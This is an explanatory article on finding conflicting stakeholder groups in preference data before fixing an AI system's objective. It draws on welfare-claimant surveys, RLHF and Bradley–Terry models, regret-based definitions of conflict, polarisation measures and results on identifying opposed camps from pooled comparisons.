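# Finding conflicting groups in preference data before setting an AI system's goals

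## Why averaged preferences can hide a conflict

Preference clustering means sorting people into groups by how similarly they answer questions about what they want. Developers can do this before they choose an AI system's objective, which is what they build the system to pursue, whether they write it down as rules or train it in as a score to maximise. They ask the system's stakeholders, meaning everyone it will affect, including people who never use it. They then sort the answers and check whether any groups want things that no single system could deliver. More commonly, developers combine everyone's answers into one average or one majority verdict. This takes less work and is often harmless, but it can produce an objective that suits a large group and serves a small one badly, without anyone noticing that the two groups disagreed.

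### Speed and wrongful refusals in welfare decisions

Governments have begun to use AI to process welfare applications. The software can decide faster than a public servant, but it can also refuse more people who are entitled to help. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked how many extra wrongful refusals people would accept for a faster decision. They ran three studies in the United States and the United Kingdom with 3,249 participants, some of whom were claiming benefits at the time.

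The first study surveyed 987 Americans, representative in age, sex and ethnicity, about 20% of whom were claimants. Each participant read 36 descriptions of an AI program that decided one to six weeks sooner than a public servant, who would take eight weeks, but wrongly refused 5% to 30% more applications. Participants rated their preference for each description from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half the sample, 506 people, answered for themselves. On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points of extra wrongful refusals for each week saved.

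Claimants gave lower average marks than non-claimants on all 36 trade-offs. The gap averaged 5.9 points and ranged from 0.3 to 12.8. Because claimants make up about a fifth of the sample, the overall average falls roughly 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants', even if nobody ignores the claimants. An agency could easily take the overall average as the public's view and tune its software to match.

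The second study repeated the exercise with 1,462 people in the UK, nearly half of them claimants of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. The public servant took four weeks, and the 20 trade-offs ranged from no time saved to three weeks saved and from no extra refusals to 20% more. The average rate of exchange was 5 percentage points per week, which was quite different from the first study's. But the gap between claimants and non-claimants was almost the same, at 5.7 points, and claimants again rated every trade-off lower. Even when the AI program was as fast and accurate as the public servant, participants' average answer was 45.4, which slightly favored the public servant.

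Non-claimants could perhaps speak for claimants if they understood what claimants wanted. Dong and colleagues tested this by asking the other participants to answer as a member of the opposite group would. American non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI program by 6.4 points, while American claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points. In the UK, the researchers paid £0.03 for each guess within five points of the other group's true average. Non-claimants still guessed 4.2 points too high, while claimants' guesses were off by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they knew a claimant, had claimed another benefit in the past or expected to claim soon.

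A third study asked 800 Americans to choose between two AI programs in each of 30 pairs, with no public servant as an option. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Both groups cared far more about wrongful refusals than about speed, but claimants gave refusals about 9% less weight than non-claimants did. These results fit poorly with the explanation that claimants resist the software because they fear wrongful refusal more than other people do. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise.

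These results come from members of an online survey panel answering hypothetical questions, and a gap of about six points on a hundred-point scale is modest. An earlier version of the work, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024), covered the first two studies (2,449 participants) and described the American results as exploratory because the researchers had not registered an analysis plan in advance. They registered one for the UK study, including a prediction that non-claimants would misjudge claimants, and the result matched that prediction.

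### How developers fix an objective

Developers mostly turn human wishes into an objective in one of two ways, both of which developed alongside large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes both.

One way to set an AI system's objective is to write it down. In constitutional AI, introduced by Bai and colleagues in 2022, developers write a list of principles. The model drafts an answer, then revises it several times, each time to fit a principle from the list, and the developers use the final versions as training examples. Next, a second model reads a prompt, two candidate answers and some of the principles. Its probability of choosing one answer over the other becomes further training data. Whoever writes the list has to settle any clash between the wishes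 of different stakeholders. Bai and colleagues said they wrote theirs "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes.

The other way is to learn the objective from comparisons, and its name is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three stages. Developers first show people pairs of outputs and ask which one they prefer. They then train a reward model, which is a model that gives each output a score and whose scores should predict the choices people made. Finally they train the AI system by trial and error to produce outputs that score highly. (The second model's judgements in constitutional AI also go into a reward model, so the two methods meet at this point.)

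To get from scores to choices, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If output A has the score r(A) and output B has the score r(B), then

P(a person chooses A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so A should win 73% of the time. With equal scores, each output wins half the time, and with a difference of 2, the higher-scoring one wins 88% of the time. During training, developers adjust the scores until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

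The formula gives each output a single score for everybody. If 27% of people choose B, the formula can represent this only as random variation, such as the slips and changes of mind that make anyone's choices a little inconsistent. Conitzer and colleagues write that RLHF assumes that one true reward function exists and that human preferences reflect it "up to noise". They argue that when the comparisons come from people who want different things, fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote among those people by an opaque or flawed method.

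Suppose each person in two towns of 100 people is asked once to choose between a fast benefits program and a careful one. In the divided town, 80 people firmly want the fast program and 20 firmly want the careful one. In the undecided town, everyone is unsure and would pick the fast program four times out of five. Both towns produce about 80 choices for the fast program and 20 for the careful one, so the formula gives both the same difference in score, the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39. A system trained to maximise the score then gives everyone the fast program. That is a sensible guess at what each person in the undecided town would pick, but 20 people in the divided town get a program they would have rejected every time. If the divided town had split 50 to 50, the difference in score would have been zero, the same as for a town where nobody cares either way.

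The usual datasets make it hard to tell how often real disagreement looks like the divided town. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator (a person paid to judge outputs) for each example or merge several annotators' judgements into a single label. They cite Zhang and colleagues' analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets that did record several judgements per example. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and mistakes such as misread instructions or misplaced clicks accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. HelpSteer2 was first published with only the mean of five annotators' scores, so outsiders could not tell a lukewarm consensus from a split until the individual scores were added.

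### Elicit, group, inspect

The proposal is for developers to collect stakeholders' preferences, group the participants by how similar their answers are, and check the groups for conflict before combining the answers. Roughly, groups conflict when every available way of running the system leaves at least one of them much worse off than it could have been.

The grouping step rests on a simple idea. Each participant's answers form a row in a table, and two participants are close if their rows are similar. A clustering algorithm puts close rows together. Here are four invented participants and four statements about a benefits system:

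| Participant | Faster decisions justify a few more wrongful refusals | Software may refuse a claim without a human check | Every refusal should come with reasons | People should apply by phone rather than online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | agree | agree | agree | agree |
| Ben | agree | agree | agree | disagree |
| Carla | disagree | disagree | agree | agree |
| Dev | disagree | disagree | agree | disagree |

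Ana and Ben differ on one statement, and so do Carla and Dev. Every other pair differs on two or three. Based on these counts, an algorithm set to find two groups would put Ana with Ben and Carla with Dev.

The column totals would not have revealed this. Three of the four statements have the same total, two for and two against. The totals don't show that the people who reject extra refusals are also the people who want a human check, or that both groups are divided over telephone applications. Clustering shows which answers go together in the same people.

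It does not add a verdict, which is why there is a third step. Ana and Ben say that software *may* refuse a claim unaided. They may not mind if a human checks as well, in which case a system with human checks would suit all four people. The disagreement over the first statement is harder to resolve if the agency must choose one balance between speed and error for everybody. The groups look equally opposed on both statements, and the difference shows only when someone asks what the system could actually do.

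The order of the steps matters because a reward model returns one number for each output. Once developers have fitted it to pooled data (answers combined without regard to who gave them), the scores don't show who disagreed with whom. Developers can go back to the original records only if someone kept them and they link each answer to a participant. Even then, the records may leave out the people the system affects. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) note in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that stakeholders are typically not the annotators who label the training data. The welfare study suggests that non-claimants asked to judge outputs on behalf of claimants would probably be too enthusiastic about the software.

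Bachmann and colleagues include the training objective among the decisions in which stakeholders should have a say, since it can embed trade-offs between goals such as accuracy, safety, fairness and cost. The earliest of these decisions is whether to build the system at all. Inspecting the groups can inform that decision too, and acting on the findings is much cheaper before anyone has trained a model.

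### Older forms of the idea

Sorting people by their opinions is much older than machine learning. In the 1930s the British psychologist William Stephenson proposed what became known as Q methodology. Psychologists of the time usually correlated tests across many people to learn which abilities went together, but Stephenson correlated the people with one another. In a typical Q study, each participant arranges a set of statements by how much they agree with each one, and the researcher looks for people with similar arrangements.

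Software engineers came to a similar idea because the people who commission or use a program rarely agree on what it should do. Veerappa and Letier (2011), in *Clustering Stakeholders for Requirements Decision Making*, applied clustering to decisions about requirements, the list of things a program must do. Azmeh, Mirbel and Crescenzo (2013) cite them in *Highlighting Stakeholder Communities to Support Requirements*. Chatzipetrou, Angelis and colleagues, in *Software Product Quality in Global Software Development*, had 65 people in different roles and locations prioritise 24 aspects of software quality. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which usually starts with each person in a separate group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. They did this separately for the current priorities and for those people considered ideal.

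Other work in that field clusters the requirements rather than the people. Gambo and Taveter, in *Identifying and Resolving Conflicts in Requirements by Stakeholders*, interviewed thirty pharmacy staff at a Nigerian teaching hospital and identified 101 requirements for a new information system, which stakeholders then rated. To check for conflict, they computed Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and got about 0.0001. They then sorted the requirements into five clusters. A coefficient near zero suggests disagreement, but it can come from two equal camps with exactly opposite rankings or from people who rank at random. Like an average, it doesn't show whether the stakeholders form opposing groups.

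Online opinion mapping groups people in much larger numbers than earlier methods did. The best-known example is Polis, a platform where participants vote on one another's short statements and software groups the voters.

### What happened when the welfare researchers looked for groups

Before their UK study, Dong and colleagues registered the prediction that they would find subgroups with different patterns of trade-off. They tried the grouping step with latent profile analysis, a statistical method that assumes a small number of unobserved types of participant and estimates the types from the answers alone, without data on who claims benefits. No number of types fitted clearly better than the others, and the prediction failed.

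A search for groups gave no clear answer even in the study that best supports looking beneath the average. This is probably because the gap between claimants and non-claimants was small compared with the variation among individuals. On the UK trade-off where the AI program and the public servant performed equally well, the standard deviation of the answers was 28.7 points, about five times the average gap between the two groups. Groups that overlap this much do not form separate clusters, even when their averages really differ. The researchers saw the difference because they already knew to ask whether each participant was claiming benefits. Developers who have such a label should compare the answers by label as well as by cluster, and they should not treat a failed search for clusters as proof that everyone wants the same thing.

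## When a difference in preferences is a conflict

Two groups can want different things from an AI system without being in conflict. If some users want short answers and others want long ones, a chatbot can ask each user which they prefer. To tell harmless differences like this one from conflicts, developers need to work out how much each group would lose under each available option.

### Regret and tolerance

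A group's regret under a policy is how much worse off it is than under the available policy that suits it best. (A policy is the system's way of responding to each input.) *Leave No One Undermined* (2025), a paper on deciding whom a programme should treat, defines regret for each subgroup in this way. If U_g(p) is the value that group g places on policy p, then

R_g(p) = max over q of U_g(q) − U_g(p)

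where q runs through all the available policies.

The literature on preference data seems to have no standard definition of conflict, but regret supplies a practical one. For each policy, find the regret of the group that does worst. Then find the policy that makes this worst-group regret as small as possible. The groups conflict if the result still exceeds a tolerance t, which the developers should state in advance:

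min over p of max over g of R_g(p) > t

Suppose a company must decide how its chatbot treats violent or sexual content. The company can filter strictly, not filter at all, or filter by default and let users change the setting. It will tolerate a regret of up to 4.

| Policy | Value to group A | Value to group B | A's regret | B's regret | Worst-group regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filtering | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
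| Adjustable default | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No filtering | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The groups have opposite first choices, but they don't conflict, because the adjustable default leaves each with a regret of only 2. If the setting were hard to find and reset after every conversation, both groups might value the default at only 3. Each group's regret under the default would then be 7, while each of the other two options would still leave one group with a regret of 10. No fixed option would bring the worst-group regret below 7, so the groups would conflict.

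A poll of first choices would give identical results in both cases. Averaging the values would distinguish them but would handle the second case badly. If 51 of every 100 users belong to group A, the average value is 5.1 for strict filtering, 4.9 for no filtering and 3 for the default. A company that maximises the average would filter strictly, and group B would suffer the largest regret possible.

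How much regret to tolerate is a value judgement, and a regret of 4 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) therefore divides the worst-case regret of a learned rule by the largest range of values at stake. By this measure, the default's regret rises from 20% in the first case to 70% in the second.

The definition also ignores the size of the groups. If 5% of users lose 10 points each under a policy and everyone else loses nothing, its worst-group regret is 10, although the average loss is only half a point. Planners who find this too strict can use the approach in *Leave No One Undermined*, which averages a nonlinear function of the subgroups' regrets, with a parameter for how much the planner dislikes large regrets. If the function is squaring, the first policy averages 5 (0.05 × 100), while a policy under which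 everyone loses 2 points averages 4. The planner would pick the second policy even though its average loss is four times as high.

### Changing the options can change the verdict

The company could also flip a coin before each conversation to choose between strict filtering and no filtering. Each group would then have an expected regret of 5, which is lower than the unpopular default's 7 but still above the tolerance. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds a similar use for randomising when nobody knows whether a treatment helps or harms, because it balances the worst-case regret of the two possible mistakes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies the idea to choosing between AI models. It gives each model a probability and spreads the probabilities more widely when subpopulations, such as people who write their prompts in different languages,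 disagree. But an expected regret of 5 is an average of 0 and 10. Members of each group would get the setting they like least in half of their conversations, so randomising is a poor choice if one bad conversation can do serious harm.

New options can create a conflict as well as remove one. Suppose the first case also includes a more thorough filter that group A values at 14 and group B at 0. Group A now values the adjustable default 6 less than its favorite option, instead of 2 less, and every other option is at least 10 below some group's favorite. The groups now conflict, although neither values the default any less than before. This awkward result is a good reason to count only policies that the company would seriously consider.

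For the same reason, developers have to repeat the calculation when the options change. According to *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), a limit on regret for one set of policies does not generally hold for another. The paper's method instead estimates the values behind each stakeholder's choices, and planners can reuse those estimates with a new set of policies.

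### What 1,500 people asked for

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied how people's wishes for AI differ. They used PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries. Participants were asked to write two to five sentences telling an AI language model how it should always behave. They could raise whatever they liked, and their answers averaged 40 words.

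One researcher read all the answers and made free-form notes on 400 of them. The researcher and a colleague then adapted ValueCompass, an existing list of values, by adding codes for human simulation and relationship-seeking and redefining three others. For example, "social order" came to mean AI guardrails, the limits on what a system will say or do. The researcher scored each mention of a value as 1 if it was favourable, 0 if it was mixed or unclear, and −1 if it was unfavourable. A language model also coded the whole dataset, and a second person coded a tenth of it.

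The coders agreed moderately well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.49 between the two people. Between human and model, it was 0.55 on the same sample and 0.51 across the full dataset. The first researcher had seen the model's codes before doing her own full pass, so the 0.49 is the best check of the three. Another careful reader could have produced noticeably different percentages.

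Much of the variation was in priorities. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants, and no other value got more than 23%. Participants with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. A chatbot can be truthful and polite at once, and only four people in the sample asked for less politeness. People may leave out things they take for granted, so a participant who didn't mention politeness may still want it. Different priorities lead to conflict only if developers have to give up some of one thing to get more of another. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate.

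Nobody opposed truthfulness, but participants meant different things by it. Most asked only for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, while others wanted reliable sources and the consensus of experts. A smaller group mentioned science or peer review, and some wanted the truth even if it was unpopular. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe these ideas as potentially incompatible but don't report how many people held each. An answer that gives the consensus view, cites its sources and describes the main objections could often satisfy several of them. But one answer could not satisfy both a person who wants fringe views to get equal weight and a person who thinks equal weight is misleading. To find out how common such pairs are, developers would have to ask people about particular answers, because both people would say they want "truth".

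Participants disagreed more openly about guardrails and how human a system should seem. Of the 162 people who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and 11% had mixed feelings. Of the 229 who mentioned human-likeness, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and 10% had mixed feelings. These percentages exclude everyone who didn't raise the subject. Across the whole sample, 38 people (about 2.5%) rejected guardrails and 76 rejected human-likeness.

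Many participants suggested a compromise themselves by separating what a system should do by default from what it should do when a user asks. One wrote that AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Someone who finds a chatty system creepy loses little if other people can turn the chattiness on, so human-likeness often resembles the first filtering example. Participants with mixed feelings about guardrails made similar proposals, such as warnings that users could override.

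A setting works less well for people who care about what others do with the system. Some supporters of safety measures worried about harm to third parties, and one wrote "Don't help terrorists". A filter that anyone can turn off is worth little to that person. This case is closer to the second filtering example, where both groups value the default at 3. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale regard the division over guardrails as moral rather than empirical. The survey can't show how large the resulting regret would be, because participants didn't assign values to actual policies. A few people also opposed human-likeness because they feared that AI would replace human relationships, and a private setting wouldn't address that concern either.

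Differences in factual belief are harder to see in a list of requested values. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also read 50 conversations that participants had with language models. In one, a user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. That user and a doctor might both ask for truthful answers and then rate the same reply in opposite ways. If developers calculate regret from these ratings, the two appear to be in conflict. The conflict may disappear if developers instead use what each person would want with accurate information, but then someone has to decide which information is accurate. In two of the conversations, users unknowingly chose the reply with the most errors. Researchers can remove some of this confusion by stating the relevant facts in their surveys, as the welfare researchers did when they gave every participant the same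 waiting times and error rates.

### When several answers are acceptable

People can also disagree about which answer is best and still accept more than one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) gives the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. It could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Two people who choose different dates would cast opposing votes, but each might accept the other's date, or an answer that explains both.

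To see how often this happens, Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysian participants judge AI-written answers to prompts on locally relevant and often sensitive subjects, such as religion and language policy. Each prompt had three answers, and participants could accept any number of them. Three participants judged the answers to each of the 107 prompts in the final dataset. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. Across all the individual responses to prompts, participants accepted more than one answer 70% of the time.

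The 79% is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each judgement had independently had a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. A majority also needed only two of the three participants, and only 23 prompts had more than one answer that all three accepted. The study is still useful because it shows how readily people accept several answers when the question allows it. Choosing one winner per prompt hides this. For example, the answers in the third position won on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted them on 73.

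A split vote can have several causes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes between the average direction of preference, disagreement that persists when the same people answer the same question again, and ties or abstentions. Persistent disagreement is the best sign of groups with different wishes, but it doesn't measure how much either group would lose if the other got its way.

### Measuring how divided a population is

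Political scientists have their own ways of measuring how far a population has split into camps, and developers could apply them to preference data. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, use a clustering algorithm called k-means to divide survey participants into two groups. After rescaling the answers to run from 0 to 1, they calculate three measures:

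- Separation is the gap between the two groups' average answers on an issue, averaged over all the issues.
- Dispersion is the average distance between each person's answers and the average answers of their own group. A low figure means that the groups are cohesive.
- Equality-of-Size is p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the sample. It is 1 for a 50:50 split and about 0.47 for a 90:10 split.

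On one view, polarisation is greatest when two equally large and cohesive groups are far apart. The variance of the answers wouldn't capture this. It would be high if everyone answered at random, even though there would be no camps, and low if two camps differed slightly but consistently on every issue. Looking for two peaks in the answers to each question has a similar weakness, because the people at one peak may split up on the next question.

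Young and colleagues applied the measures to 14 policy questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. Separation rose from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, with a sustained increase from 2008 to 2020, while Dispersion and Equality-of-Size barely changed. The gap between self-identified Democrats and Republicans also grew steadily from 2008 to 2020, so the trend is less likely to be an artifact of k-means, the clustering algorithm. But the researchers always set k-means to find two groups, so it would split any population in two. If the answers to a single question were spread evenly between 0 and 1, k-means would split them in the middle and Separation would be 0.5.

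These measures describe the distance between answers, not regret. If groups A and B are equally large, and everyone in A wants the chatbot to filter strictly while everyone in B does not, polarisation on that question is at its maximum, whether each group's regret under the adjustable default is 2 or 7. Conversely, if two groups agree exactly on 13 questions and are at opposite ends on the fourteenth, Separation is only about 0.07, but their regret could still be large if the system has to settle the fourteenth question.

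The polarisation measure also depends on group size. Equality-of-Size is about 0.29 when one group is 5% of the population, so that population scores as much less polarised than an evenly split one. This makes sense for researchers who worry about a democracy dividing into rival camps, but being small doesn't lower a group's regret. Dispersion is more directly useful to developers. A group's regret usually summarises the losses of many people, and if they have little in common, the policy that is best for the group on average may suit few of them.

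Answers may also not show how strongly people feel. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), choices pooled from anonymous people with different tastes can leave even the population's average preference undetermined. The paper's method also uses how long people took to choose, which gives some information about how strong their preferences are.

### Comparing one group's loss with another's

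The filtering example assumes that a loss of 2 points means the same thing for both groups. Many economists have denied that anyone could know this. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1932, "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". Kenneth Arrow, whose work shaped the modern theory of collective choice, held that such comparisons have no meaning.

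The objection matters in practice because rescaling one group's values can turn a case without conflict into a conflict. If we multiply group B's values in the table by ten, to get 0, 80 and 100, group B would still make the same choices, so we can't tell from its behaviour which set of numbers is right. But B's regret under the default is now 20, while A's regret under no filtering is only 10. No filtering is therefore now the policy with the smallest worst-group regret.

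The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparing levels of welfare (whether A is better off than B) from comparing units (whether A gains more from a change than B does). Comparing regret across groups requires only the second. Regret is a difference between two values, so adding 100 to all of B's values would leave B's regret unchanged. Developers therefore don't have to decide which group is better off overall.

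The simplest solution is to give everyone the same range, as in the table, where both groups' values run from 0 to 10. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defends equal maximum and minimum values as a fair way to settle disagreements when an AI system combines many people's wishes. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that a common range stops people from outweighing others by reporting enormous values. But it also gives one person's mild annoyance the same weight as another's serious injury if each is that person's worst outcome. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) cautions that fitting people's values to a bounded scale does not make them comparable.

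List accepts that evidence alone can't settle the matter but thinks comparison is still possible. He compares the problem to translation, where several schemes may fit everything a language's speakers say, and people choose one by long-standing convention. People could similarly agree to treat something observable as a fixed sign of welfare. A benefits agency might measure regret in wrongful refusals or weeks of delay, which it can count in the same way for everyone. The agency would still be making a moral choice, since a week's delay is worse for a claimant with no savings.

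Rough comparisons may be enough. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) shows that even very weak assumptions about comparability can rule out many options. Suppose the company knows only that one of B's points is worth between 0.5 and 2 of A's. Measured in A's points, the smallest worst-group regret in the first filtering example is then between 2 and 4. In the second, the best fixed option has a worst-group regret between 5 and 10. With a tolerance of 4, the first example is within tolerance and the second exceeds it, wherever the true exchange rate falls in that range.

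Developers could also avoid comparing the size of losses by asking which options people find acceptable, as Chua and colleagues did, and looking for a policy that every group accepts. This still treats "acceptable" as the same standard for everyone. A group that rejects everything except its first choice could make almost any difference look like a conflict. More generally, Baccelli (2023), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues that the old claim that collective choice needs comparisons of welfare is false when read strictly, but survives in a broader form.

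## Which questions can reveal opposed groups

Developers can calculate a group's regret only if they know the group exists. Some questionnaires cannot reveal opposed groups no matter how many people fill them in, so developers need to think about the form of the question before they collect answers.

### What each format records

| Format | What a participant does | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
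| Vote | Agrees, disagrees or passes on a statement | How much the participant cares, and what they would give up |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two outputs | Whether both are acceptable, or neither |
| Ranking | Orders three or more outputs, or picks the best of them | How far apart the outputs are |
| Q-sort | Arranges a set of statements from least to most agreeable | Whether the participant likes most of them or hardly any |
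| Open text | Writes what they want | Their view of anything they don't mention |

Voting is quick, so each participant can give an opinion on dozens of statements. But people with opposed views can cast the same vote. Suppose the company in the filtering example asks people to vote on the adjustable default. A person who wants strict filtering and a person who wants no filter may both vote "disagree", and the company would need further statements about strict filtering and no filtering to tell them apart. A pass is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the participant is neutral, undecided, confused or bored.

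Rating scales seem to record more than comparisons do, but people use the scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares the two formats on experts' aesthetic judgements. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each expert's scores at the ends of the scale (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. An algorithm that groups people by such scores might put experts who favour extreme numbers together, whatever their taste. The experts' rankings were closer to the consensus in pairwise comparisons (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than in ratings (0.71 to 0.87).

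A question format that produces more agreement is not always better for finding disagreement. Xu and colleagues argue that pairwise comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking replies and lose nuances that ratings preserve, so they recommend collecting several kinds of feedback. A Q-sort is a partial compromise. Participants place the statements relative to one another, so it matters less how freely each of them says "strongly agree". The drawback is that a participant who likes every statement and one who dislikes every statement can produce the same arrangement.

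Open text is the only format in the table that lets people raise subjects the developers hadn't considered. But it is a poor way to count how many people hold a view, as the survey of 1,500 people's wishes for AI showed. Developers can use open text to learn what to ask, then a fixed format to find out who disagrees.

### How two camps disappear from pooled comparisons

In the earlier example of two towns, a single pairwise question could not distinguish a firm minority from general indecision. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that even asking about more pairs can fail completely when each person answers only one question.

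They describe each output by a list of features, such as how cautious, warm or long it is. Each person has a list of weights, b, showing how much they like each feature. A negative weight means they dislike it. The person's score for an output is the sum of each weight times the matching feature. For two outputs x and y, let d be the person's score for x minus their score for y, and let σ(d) be the probability that they choose x under the Bradley–Terry formula.

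The function σ satisfies σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d), so if one person picks x 88% of the time, a person with exactly opposite weights picks it 12% of the time.

Now suppose that half the population has the weights b and the other half has −b. The share of all answers that favour x is

½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½σ(d) + ½(1 − σ(d)) = ½

This calculation doesn't depend on which outputs x and y are, so every possible comparison splits 50 to 50. It also doesn't depend on b, so the result is the same whether the two camps differ slightly, differ strongly, or b is zero and everyone is indifferent. Asking more people or asking about more pairs only confirms the even split.

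The camps don't have to be the same size for this to cause trouble. If 70% of people have the weights b and 30% have −b, the share that favours x is

0.7σ(d) + 0.3(1 − σ(d)) = 0.4σ(d) + 0.6 × ½

A population in which 40% of people have the weights b and 60% are indifferent would give exactly the same answers. A developer looking at the pooled data could easily conclude that most people are indifferent and the rest want b, even though 30% of people want the opposite.

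Exact opposites are a special case, and other populations are easier to recover. Suppose developers know that participants are of exactly two types, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that pooled comparisons then determine both sets of scores, except for a set of values with measure zero. Scores drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never fall in that set. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, calls this generic identifiability. Strict identifiability allows no exceptions, apart from swapping the types' labels.

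This offers limited reassurance because developers rarely know the number of types beforehand, and the exceptions include two groups who want exactly opposite things, the case developers most need to detect. Groups that are nearly opposite can be recovered in theory, but if they are also about equal in size, their pooled answers stay close to 50-50. Developers might need an enormous sample to learn anything from such small deviations from an even split.

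### Why a third option helps

As a simple remedy, Chidambaram and colleagues propose showing each person three outputs and asking for the best one. Suppose the chatbot company offers strict, moderate and no filtering, with strictness values of 1, 0 and −1. Half the users put a weight of 2 on strictness and half put −2. The chance of choosing an option is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) for all three. Users who like strictness choose strict filtering 86.7% of the time, moderate filtering 11.7% and no filtering 1.6%. For users who dislike strictness, these percentages are reversed.

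| Population | Strict or moderate? | Strict or none? | Moderate or none? | Strict, moderate or none? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed camps | 50 : 50 | 50 : 50 | 50 : 50 | 44 : 12 : 44 |
| Everyone indifferent | 50 : 50 | 50 : 50 | 50 : 50 | 33 : 33 : 33 |

Pairwise comparisons give the same results in both populations, but the three-way question distinguishes them because moderate filtering is neither camp's favourite. A single set of scores can't explain the divided population's answers. If everyone shared the same scores, adding a third option would not change the ratio between the other two. The three-way ratio of 44 to 12 between strict and moderate filtering would then mean that strict filtering wins 79% of direct comparisons, but it wins only 50%.

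A little algebra shows why two options are not enough. Suppose a person values one output at v and every alternative at 0. When v is small, the chance that they choose the output is about

- 1/2 + v/4 if there is one alternative
- 1/3 + 2v/9 + v²/27 if there are two alternatives

In a population with two equal and opposite groups, the positive and negative values of v cancel out. Their squares don't, but only the second formula contains a square. The spread of people's preferences therefore affects three-way choices but not two-way choices.

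A question that can reveal two groups in principle may still need many participants, because the effect on the overall results can be small. If v is 0.5 for one group and −0.5 for the other, 34.2% of people choose the output instead of 33.3%. It would take about 11,000 answers for this difference to reach two standard errors.

The general theorem comes from economics. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, studied a model that researchers had used for thirty years to analyse choices such as which product to buy. They proved that choices among several options determine the whole distribution of weights in the population, without any assumption about its shape. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the result for AI outputs, with these conditions:

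- Each question has at least three options.
- A person's score for an output is a weighted sum of features that the developers already know.
- The features vary enough, and in enough directions, to separate the effects of different weights. Fox and colleagues need only small variations.
- Very large weights are rare enough for the averages of the weights' powers to determine the distribution. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy this.
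- The outputs a person sees don't depend on that person's preferences.
- The number of participants is unlimited, although each has to answer only once.

Real data can break several of these conditions. If a model's cautious replies are always its long ones, developers can't tell from any number of choices whether people dislike caution or length. If users write their own prompts, those who resent filters may ask different questions from those who want them, so the outputs they see depend on their preferences. In the filtering example, the weighted sum also can't describe someone who likes moderate filtering best unless the developers add a feature that measures how moderate the filtering is. Chidambaram and colleagues leave the extension to other kinds of reward as an open question.

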